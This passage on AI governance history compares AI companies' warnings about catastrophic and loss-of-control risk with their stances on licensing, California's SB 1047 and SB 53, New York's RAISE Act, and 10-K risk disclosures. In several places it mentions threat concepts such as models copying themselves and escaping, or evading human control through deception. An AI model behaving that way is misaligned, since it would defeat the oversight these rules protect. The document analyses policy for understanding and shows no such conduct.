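On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that he most feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but did not mention extinction.

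He was more specific about remedies, proposing an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", according to a remark quoted with Perrigo's article. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape "into the wild". He therefore raised loss of control with the senators, but as something to test for, not as his worst fear. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and asked for rules on particular uses of AI.

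On 22 May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published "Governance of superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. They wrote that AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields within ten years, and that the possibility of existential risk meant the world could not just react to problems. They suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capabilities. They also proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict how companies used their systems.

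The post also argued that companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold should remain free of licences and audits, and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. This exemption would protect smaller developers, which counts against the charge that OpenAI wanted rules to burden its rivals, but it would also exempt OpenAI's products at the time.

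On 24 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London. Sunak's office afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The same day, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the threat, saying OpenAI had no plans to leave.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three best-known laboratories signed it: Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Sutskever and Mira Murati of OpenAI, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. The chief executives of the five listed companies,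 Pichai, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Jassy and Huang, did not sign.

The sentence named the worst outcome but not its cause, so someone worried about engineered viruses could sign it alongside someone worried about machines that resist being shut down. It also proposed no law. This helped the organisers collect hundreds of signatures, and companies could let their executives sign without committing to anything.

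### The June comments on accountability

The companies had to be more specific in June, when they answered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. NTIA had asked how to hold AI developers accountable, for instance through audits, and received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). The table compares the main proposals in OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) and Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023).

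| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control named? | Indirectly, in a clause about models not "properly aligned with human values" | Indirectly, through proposed tests for deception and autonomy |
| Would developers need a licence? | Yes, and a licence for computing providers could help with enforcement | Not among its main recommendations, but a model above a risk threshold could need a regulator's approval before release |
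| Would they register training? | Possibly, for models expected to be highly capable | Yes, in a confidential government registry, before training starts |
| Which models would be covered? | Future ones likely to be more capable than models already shown to be safe | Highly capable general-purpose models, with registration for large training runs |
| Would outsiders test the models? | Outside assessment may become more valuable, but how to choose assessors needs more work | Yes, developers would have to let outsiders try to make a model misbehave before releasing it |

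OpenAI submitted its comment to NTIA on 12 June, 13 days after Altman signed the extinction statement. The comment does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its strongest warning is of "significant risks to public safety". On 5 July the company wrote on its website that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The difference is partly because NTIA had asked about audits, which gave OpenAI less reason to discuss extinction. But OpenAI also asked the government to require licences, and it did not mention extinction, the most serious reason for them.

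OpenAI's position had also changed less since its EU paper than its call for licensing suggests. In 2022 it had argued that GPT-3 and similar systems should not face the strictest rules. In 2023 it asked for strict rules on "future generations" of models, which would still have spared its current products the heaviest duties. But a licensing requirement could later have stopped OpenAI from training a new model, a much greater burden than anything it had complained about to the EU.

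Anthropic gave officials more detail about what to test for. It described its own research on whether models express a desire to acquire power, and mentioned the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was trying to "detect existential risks from AI". Under Anthropic's plan, the government would first fund research to establish a risk threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold and the safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt the model's release and notify regulators. Anthropic also opposed requiring developers to make models fully understandable, which it said none could yet do, and making them liable for every harm, which it said would discourage innovation.

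Microsoft's *Governing AI* had already called for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Google told NTIA that a central body such as NIST should advise each industry's regulators, a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement that it preferred to a "Department of AI". MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that Google and IBM told the White House in July that they too opposed a single AI regulator. Google's advice had therefore changed little since 2016, even though the head of its AI laboratory had just signed a statement about extinction.

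In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that most people and businesses could download and adapt. This was at odds with licensing, because revoking a developer's licence would not have recalled the copies people already had.

### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues on 6 July 2023, made the most detailed case for licensing. The lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The 24 authors also included university researchers and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Two of them were Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2, and Eric Horvitz, whose ideas about safe failure Microsoft had sent to the White House in 2016. According to a note in the paper, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim.

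Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their four examples of such abilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out extremely damaging cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The first three mainly involve misuse, and the last is loss of control.

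Anderljung and colleagues argued that three features make these models hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Developers struggle to ensure that a released model never does harm, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread quickly, since people can copy or steal them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during development, because a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may be too late.

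They proposed that governments and outside experts work with industry to set safety standards, and that developers tell regulators what they are building. They thought self-regulation would not be enough, and suggested giving an authority the power to enforce the standards, perhaps by requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to develop one. The first standards would require developers to assess a model's dangers before release, let outside experts examine it, base release decisions on the results, and watch for new problems afterwards.

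Anderljung and colleagues also warned that, under their own plan, licensing could slow innovation and strengthen established firms, and that industry might capture the regulator. Critics soon made the same accusation against the companies that employed some of the coauthors. The warning gave lawmakers a reason to be careful about who wrote the standards, though it didn't remove the conflict of interest.

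### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia joined a second group in September. The companies promised to:

- test models before release, partly with outside experts, and publish reports on their abilities and limits
- share information about risks with governments and one another
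- protect unreleased models from theft and let outsiders report flaws
- develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI on major problems such as cancer.

Testers would look for dangers that included help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability of models to copy themselves. Meta and Amazon, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, thus agreed to a document that covered a form of loss of control. They may have found this easier because they only had to agree to test for an ability, without saying how likely a disaster was.

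Several of the commitments, including the one on testing, applied only to models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the companies could keep selling their existing products unchanged. The commitments had no penalties of their own, though consumer law on deceptive claims still applied. Many described things the companies said they already did, but outsiders could still measure the companies against them.

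Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to research safety and share their findings with governments. Membership was open only to companies that built frontier models and showed a commitment to safety. Meta and Amazon joined in 2024. The four founders had disagreed about creating a licensing agency, but they could all support an organisation they would run themselves.

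### From company papers into official texts

Governments were using some of this language within months. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and test results to the government. In November, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain on the safety of "frontier AI". The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

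| Idea | Earlier source | Later official text |
|---|---|---|
| Models that evade human control through deception | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Biden's executive order, in almost the same words |
| A threshold of 10²⁶ calculations used in training | *Frontier AI Regulation*, as an example | Biden's executive order, as the trigger for reporting |
| Models that copy themselves | Safety research at the laboratories; Altman's testimony | The White House commitments; the introductory text of the AI Act |
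| "Frontier" models as a separate category | *Frontier AI Regulation*; the Frontier Model Forum | The Bletchley Declaration |
| Extinction as a global priority | The statement of 30 May | Von der Leyen's speech |

The clearest case is the executive order, whose definition of a dangerous model included one that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had used nearly identical wording in a July paper, so the resemblance is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It shows that by late 2023 officials were defining the danger with the help of people who worked for the developers, whereas in 2016 they had relied on private-sector experts to conclude that it was remote. It doesn't show that the companies dictated the order, because academics and non-profit researchers had also helped to write the paper, and some of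 its ideas were older than the companies' interest in them.

Officials mostly adopted the parts they could measure or test. The executive order required reports but no licences, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress came closest to Altman's proposal in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license developers. The outline listed GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, whereas OpenAI had asked for licences only for future models. Congress never turned the outline into law, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to accept a licence for a product it was already selling.

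## California's SB 1047 and the laws proposed after it

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have let a court enforce promises the leading AI companies had so far made voluntarily. Less than nine months earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement on extinction risk. The bill was weaker than the licensing Altman had recommended to the U.S. Senate in 2023. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported it as the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies would not need a government agency's permission to train a model.

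### What the bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, and used computing that cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model would take on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ further calculations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but not the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described covered models as "not yet known to exist".

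The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
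- other harms of comparable severity.

The weapons and cyberattack clauses mainly concern misuse. The clause on limited oversight could cover loss of control, but it would also cover a destructive model that its developer could still stop. Lawmakers excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a chatbot that repeated a public textbook.

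SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run the tests and keep detailed records of the results. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Reportable incidents included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

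Opponents called the bill's shutdown requirement a "kill switch". The requirement covered training and any copies of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages. But the developer's duty was to take "reasonable care", so a disaster alone would not have proved a violation. To judge this, a court would consider how good the company's plan was, whether the company had followed it, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers.

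### How the amendments changed it

Wiener amended the bill several times. Bensinger reported in *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* that Wiener relied partly on advice from Anthropic. The table compares the version the Assembly committee analysed in June with the one the legislature passed at the end of August.

| Subject | June 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model |
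| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division would review companies' certifications and accredit auditors | No such division; a nine-member board would approve an existing agency's rules on which models to cover |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of development costs, excluding labour, then 30% | Up to 10% of computing costs, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it after harm or an imminent threat | Not among the listed remedies |
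| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Prices | Developers and computing providers had to publish uniform prices | Removed |

Wiener also removed criminal penalties for perjury. Most of the changes favoured developers, but outside audits would have started two years earlier.

### The case against the bill

The companies mostly left denials of the danger to trade groups. In August NetChoice (2024), whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, joined seven other business and policy groups in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research that language models can't acquire new skills independently and therefore pose "no existential threat to humanity". Even if that research is right, it covers only what a model might do by itself and doesn't address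 whether someone could use one to help build a weapon.

NetChoice's better argument was that the law should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. The law treats most tools this way. This approach works less well for a weapon that could kill thousands, because punishment comes too late and may not deter someone who wants to kill that many people.

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted that efforts to regulate AI safety were critical, but objected to the bill's approach. It said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". These descriptions were odd because by then the bill required only reasonable care.

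Meta also objected to the bill's methods. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener in June that Meta shared his goal of safe development but that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the tests he wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had already promised the White House that it would test its most powerful new models. The two positions are compatible because a company that tests voluntarily doesn't risk a penalty if a court later decides its tests were inadequate.

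Sherman also said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations" on companies that release models openly. Wiener correctly replied that the bill did not ban open release. But it would have required developers to take reasonable care that copies of their models, including some that others had modified, did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the bill would have burdened its business more than OpenAI's, unless Meta could show that its models were safe even after someone removed the safeguards.

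Google warned lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). In making this argument about competitiveness, Google neither accepted nor denied that AI was dangerous. Wiener replied that technology companies had also predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that no exodus had happened.

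OpenAI argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate the risks the bill addressed. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier AI safely. But Kwon argued that the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was a matter of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He said that if states competed with those agencies for scarce specialists, everyone would be less prepared. He also warned that separate state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. He thought states should deal with matters such as bias in hiring and deepfakes.

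Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that Wiener said the letter did not "criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener's statement is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and the new board. But he did not say that the tests, audits or shutdown requirement would fail, or that OpenAI could not comply.

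OpenAI's concern about expertise was reasonable, because some information about weapons is classified and a state agency may not have access to it. The bill partly addressed this by telling developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and by giving way to any federal law that pre-empted it. Kwon pointed to three federal bills OpenAI supported, which would have given the institute formal backing, expanded researchers' access to computing, and paid for education in AI. As he described them, none would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it.

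OpenAI also cited a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat in Congress, opposing the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Kwon quoted her warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere, but not her complaint that the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks, which OpenAI had described in public a year earlier.

### Anthropic's two letters

In its first letter, on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all its proposed changes. It described catastrophic risk from misuse and from AI systems that might "act autonomously in destructive ways". It also said that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

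Anthropic mainly objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, and that officials who had never built a frontier model might require the wrong ones. Its own leaders had spent months writing their Responsible Scaling Policy, yet found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

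The company proposed instead that:

1. every large developer should have to publish a safety plan, but should decide for itself what the plan contains
2. before any harm occurs, the state should mainly enforce honesty about the plan
3. if a catastrophe happens and a poor plan contributed to it, the developer should share the liability, even if someone else misused the model.

Anthropic called the rule on liability the core of its proposal, and defended it by contrasting AI models with laptops. It argued that a court wouldn't blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent that. But an AI developer can, in principle, train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to try.

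This reasoning works for harms that a company can survive and pay for. It is weaker for the disasters Anthropic has warned about, because the damage from a successful biological attack could exceed everything the company owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A company that might go bankrupt anyway has less reason to worry about additional liability. Rules that apply before any harm occurs would help most in those cases, but only if officials knew what to require.

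Anthropic also asked for smaller changes, such as 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protections and no identity checks on large customers of computing providers. Wiener accepted only some of its requests.

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version of the bill was "halfway between" the original and the one Anthropic had suggested. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". It still worried that auditors might focus on the wrong things and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, but it thought a company of its size could manage the burden.

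Amodei thought the bill's greatest benefit was requiring companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, because nothing then specifically stopped them from misleading the public about their tests. He warned of serious misuse within one to three years. Unlike the July letter, this one did not mention AI systems acting autonomously.

Amodei did not fully endorse the bill, and legislators had already weakened it at Anthropic's request. But he wrote to the governor before the decision that a binding law that would cost his company money was probably worth having, and neither OpenAI nor Google did the same.

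### Musk and the companies' employees

Five days later Elon Musk, who by then ran the AI company xAI, wrote on X that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and the law would have applied to xAI once it trained a large enough model. He was also suing OpenAI and trying to catch up with it, so rules that slowed the leading companies might have helped him.

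On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and xAI's head of legal affairs.

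Support from employees who own shares is more credible because they lose money if regulation hurts their company. The employees also had something to gain, because the bill would have protected staff who told the state about dangers. Existing law mainly protected people who reported something illegal, and most of what worried these employees was legal. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but their support shows that some people who knew how the companies tested their models considered the requirements practical.

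Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI earlier that year, supported the bill. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the required approval, and he thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. He said a company should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures" when large sums of money are at stake.

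### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not they involved high-risk settings or sensitive data.

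Newsom did not accept the main arguments of OpenAI or the trade groups. He disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve", and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. His point about smaller models would, if anything, justify a broader law than the one he vetoed. His point about high-risk uses resembles the position OpenAI, Google and Microsoft took on the EU's AI Act in 2022.

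The commentary newsletter Obsolete argued that Newsom had given in to industry and political pressure. His stated reasons for the veto don't prove or disprove that. He signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that year.

### Fearing the risk and rejecting the bill

The companies' strongest reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that someone can fear a danger and still think a particular law against it is bad. A poor law might require useless tests, miss the dangerous models or discredit better laws. Anthropic made the last point, writing that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be if people associated catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules".

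Dean Ball, a policy researcher outside the companies, gives serious reasons for this view in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He agrees that frontier companies pose unique risks and that researchers don't fully understand how to control their models, but he argues that AI changes too fast for thresholds like the one in SB 1047. A model at the frontier today will be ordinary in a few years, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller firms. "Reasoning" models, which improve through extra training after the main stage, also fell below some existing thresholds despite being among the most capable.

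SB 1047's minimum training cost of $100 million partly avoided the problem of covering smaller firms, because models that became cheap to train would fall below it. The minimum also made it easier to miss a cheap but dangerous model, as Newsom complained. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Under his plan, developers who chose to accept oversight from government-authorised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers do with their models.

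The reply is therefore sound in principle, but a company that objected only to one state's version of a rule can be expected to support a comparable rule from the right level of government. OpenAI had the chance to do so the following year.

### What the companies asked of Washington in 2025

In March 2025, in comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and replace them with a voluntary partnership, in which companies would share information about their models and receive relief from state rules. OpenAI's Jason Kwon had opposed SB 1047 seven months earlier, arguing for federal regulation instead, but OpenAI was now asking for state rules to be removed without equivalent federal ones.

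Google also asked for federal law to take precedence. It wrote that AI policy had given "disproportionate attention to the risks", and argued that a developer often can't see or control how other businesses use its model. Anthropic predicted that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as late 2026, and asked the government to build up its ability to test any powerful model for dangers to national security. It also wanted tighter chip export controls and better security at the laboratories, but did not ask in that submission for a law like SB 1047.

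In May Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the companies. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had asked him about a "heavy-handed" approval process like Europe's, which invited a negative answer. But the licences Altman had proposed in 2023 were also a form of government approval. He may have changed his mind about the drawbacks of such a system, and competition from China had become a larger concern in Washington. He didn't explain to the senators whether the danger that had led him to propose licences had changed.

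In November 2025, OpenAI still warned of that danger but no longer presented licensing as a response to it. It wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them. It also suggested that research might help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

Meanwhile, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

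### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's report, and his office described the bill as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

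SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Lawmakers left out SB 1047's compulsory audits, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The law is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, but it omits the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had requested.

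Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. This was a reasonable way to avoid duplicate paperwork, though federal testing agreements were voluntary. OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it. Because the law mostly requires things the leading companies had already promised, their acceptance is weaker evidence of their convictions than Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is of its own.

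New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it as too broad, although the company took no formal position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it but said they would prefer a federal law.

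Both companies accepted state laws once the laws were mainly about disclosure. Only Anthropic later became clearly more favourable to stricter rules. It had written in its August 2024 letter that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", when people knew more about which precautions worked. In 2026, Amodei called for a federal power to order pauses, which goes well beyond anything in SB 1047.

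### Money in elections

In 2025, people and companies in the industry also began spending heavily on elections. In August, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national framework for AI and opposes a "patchwork" of state laws. In November, it announced that it would try to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

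Brockman's donations were personal, and OpenAI has distanced itself from the group. But he had co-written "Governance of superintelligence", OpenAI's 2023 proposal for international oversight. Although someone who wants strong international rules can consistently oppose 50 different state laws, spending millions against the sponsor of a modest safety law is harder to explain when no federal or international rule exists to replace it.

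Meta set up its own political groups in 2025, including one for California, to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The gift also serves Anthropic's reputation, and might help it shape rules that suit a company with an established safety programme. Still, by 2026 the companies disagreed enough about binding laws that Anthropic and the president of OpenAI gave large sums to opposite sides.

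## Annual reports and share prospectuses

US law requires listed companies to tell investors every year what could seriously hurt the business, in a report called a 10-K. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, began warning investors about AI years before ChatGPT. By 2024 their 10-Ks covered biased data and harmful side effects, but not the catastrophe that some of their executives had publicly called a global priority to prevent.

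### The first warnings, 2018 and 2019

In its 10-K of August 2018, Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that datasets might be insufficient or biased. It added that controversial data practices by Microsoft or others could make people less willing to accept AI. Microsoft warned that these problems could undermine its AI's predictions and decisions, exposing the company to competitive harm, legal liability and damage to its reputation. Alphabet followed in February 2019, writing that products using AI could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". The online magazine InsideHook considered Microsoft's wording more transparent than Alphabet's.

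Amazon also added AI to its risk factors that month, but only as one of several fields where it was unclear how existing laws, such as those on libel and privacy, would apply. IBM had listed no AI risks in its report for 2017, although it claimed in that report to lead the market for AI software.

The first AI risk factors from Microsoft and Alphabet drew partly on experience, describing the kind of trouble that had already embarrassed the two companies. In 2018 researchers had found that Microsoft's face-analysis service was much worse at identifying the gender of black women than of white men, and Google had given up a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. This fits the legal and investor explanation, under which companies disclose what has harmed them or soon might. Neither company mentioned loss of control, which is unsurprising for the time, since most engineers in the industry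 thought the problem was decades away.

David Larcker, who studied corporate governance at Stanford, said at the time that investors learned almost nothing from common items such as the risk of a recession, but that unusual ones could show what managers were thinking about. He expected AI to become a common item, as cybersecurity had.

### How Microsoft's warning grew

Microsoft's wording is the easiest to follow because the company kept adding to it.

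| 10-K | Problems Microsoft had named by then |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Flawed algorithms, insufficient or biased data, controversial data practices |
| July 2022 | Also harm to individuals or society, proposed EU rules, and controversy over human rights, privacy and employment |
| July 2023 | Also offensive or illegal AI-generated content, unintended consequences, and unplanned uses by customers |
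| July 2024 | Also inaccurate content, copyright claims, and products that conflict with Microsoft's own AI policies |
| July 2026 | Also agents that act autonomously, users' dependence on AI companions, and failures that have already happened |

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2022), its last before ChatGPT's release, already used broad wording about AI risk. The company acknowledged that poor development or use of AI could "cause harm to individuals or society", a phrase that could cover anything from a rejected loan application to a disaster.

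Microsoft filed its next 10-K in late July 2023. Two months earlier, its chief technology officer had signed the extinction statement, and its president had asked governments to require "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure. The AI risk factor in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2023) came closest to discussing human control in the sentence "Human review of certain outputs may be required." It gave more space to harmful content and possible legal violations. Microsoft also warned, in a separate passage, that generative AI could give hackers new ways to attack its systems.

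Three years later, Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) extended the sentence about human review to "agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously". This is the closest it came to warning about loss of control. But Microsoft treated oversight as something it might have to provide, and didn't discuss what would happen if oversight failed. It didn't raise that possibility in its warnings about cybersecurity and software quality either, although eight months earlier it had set up a team to build superintelligence that stays subordinate to people.

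Microsoft raised the subject indirectly. It listed "frontier model safety" among the areas that governments were regulating, and warned that governments might restrict advanced models for reasons of safety or national security. Microsoft therefore told shareholders that rules against dangerous models could cost it money, but it did not describe the dangers those rules were meant to prevent.

Microsoft also became more direct about the past. It wrote in 2026 that its AI had sometimes had unintended consequences or broken the company's own policies, and that it expected more such cases. Companies have a legal reason to write this way, because saying that something "could" happen when it already has may mislead investors. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had continued to describe the misuse of users' data as a mere possibility for two years after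 learning that it had happened.

### A study of 30,000 filings

Microsoft's choices might only reflect the habits of its own lawyers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took a much wider sample, searching more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI". They found about 50,700 different sentences about AI. When they checked 385 matches by hand, only two were unrelated to AI, though they couldn't tell how many relevant sentences the search had missed.

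The share of companies that named AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%, mostly after 2022. The warnings were short, averaging 2.7 sentences per company in 2024. About a quarter of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of them may have feared hackers or competitors who use AI, but lawyers were probably also adding AI to their lists of risks as a precaution.

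Large companies changed even faster. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counted 55 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, that mentioned AI anywhere in their 10-Ks for 2019, and 444 for 2024. By then, most of the discussion of AI had also moved from the description of the business to the risk factors.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI passages in 50 filings for 2024 to find out what the warnings covered. The filings came from the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had named AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently labelled 444 sentences and settled disagreements by discussion. "Societal" risks included misuse, discrimination, privacy and failures of the AI system itself.

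| Average sentences per filing | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies new to AI risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The averages look too high to be counts of separate sentences. The 20 companies new to AI risk supplied about 109 sentences, or five or six each, yet the table shows an average of nine on legal risk alone. The researchers probably counted labels, and one sentence could have several. The proportions are still informative, and the largest technology companies wrote about twice as much on legal risk as on all harms to society combined.

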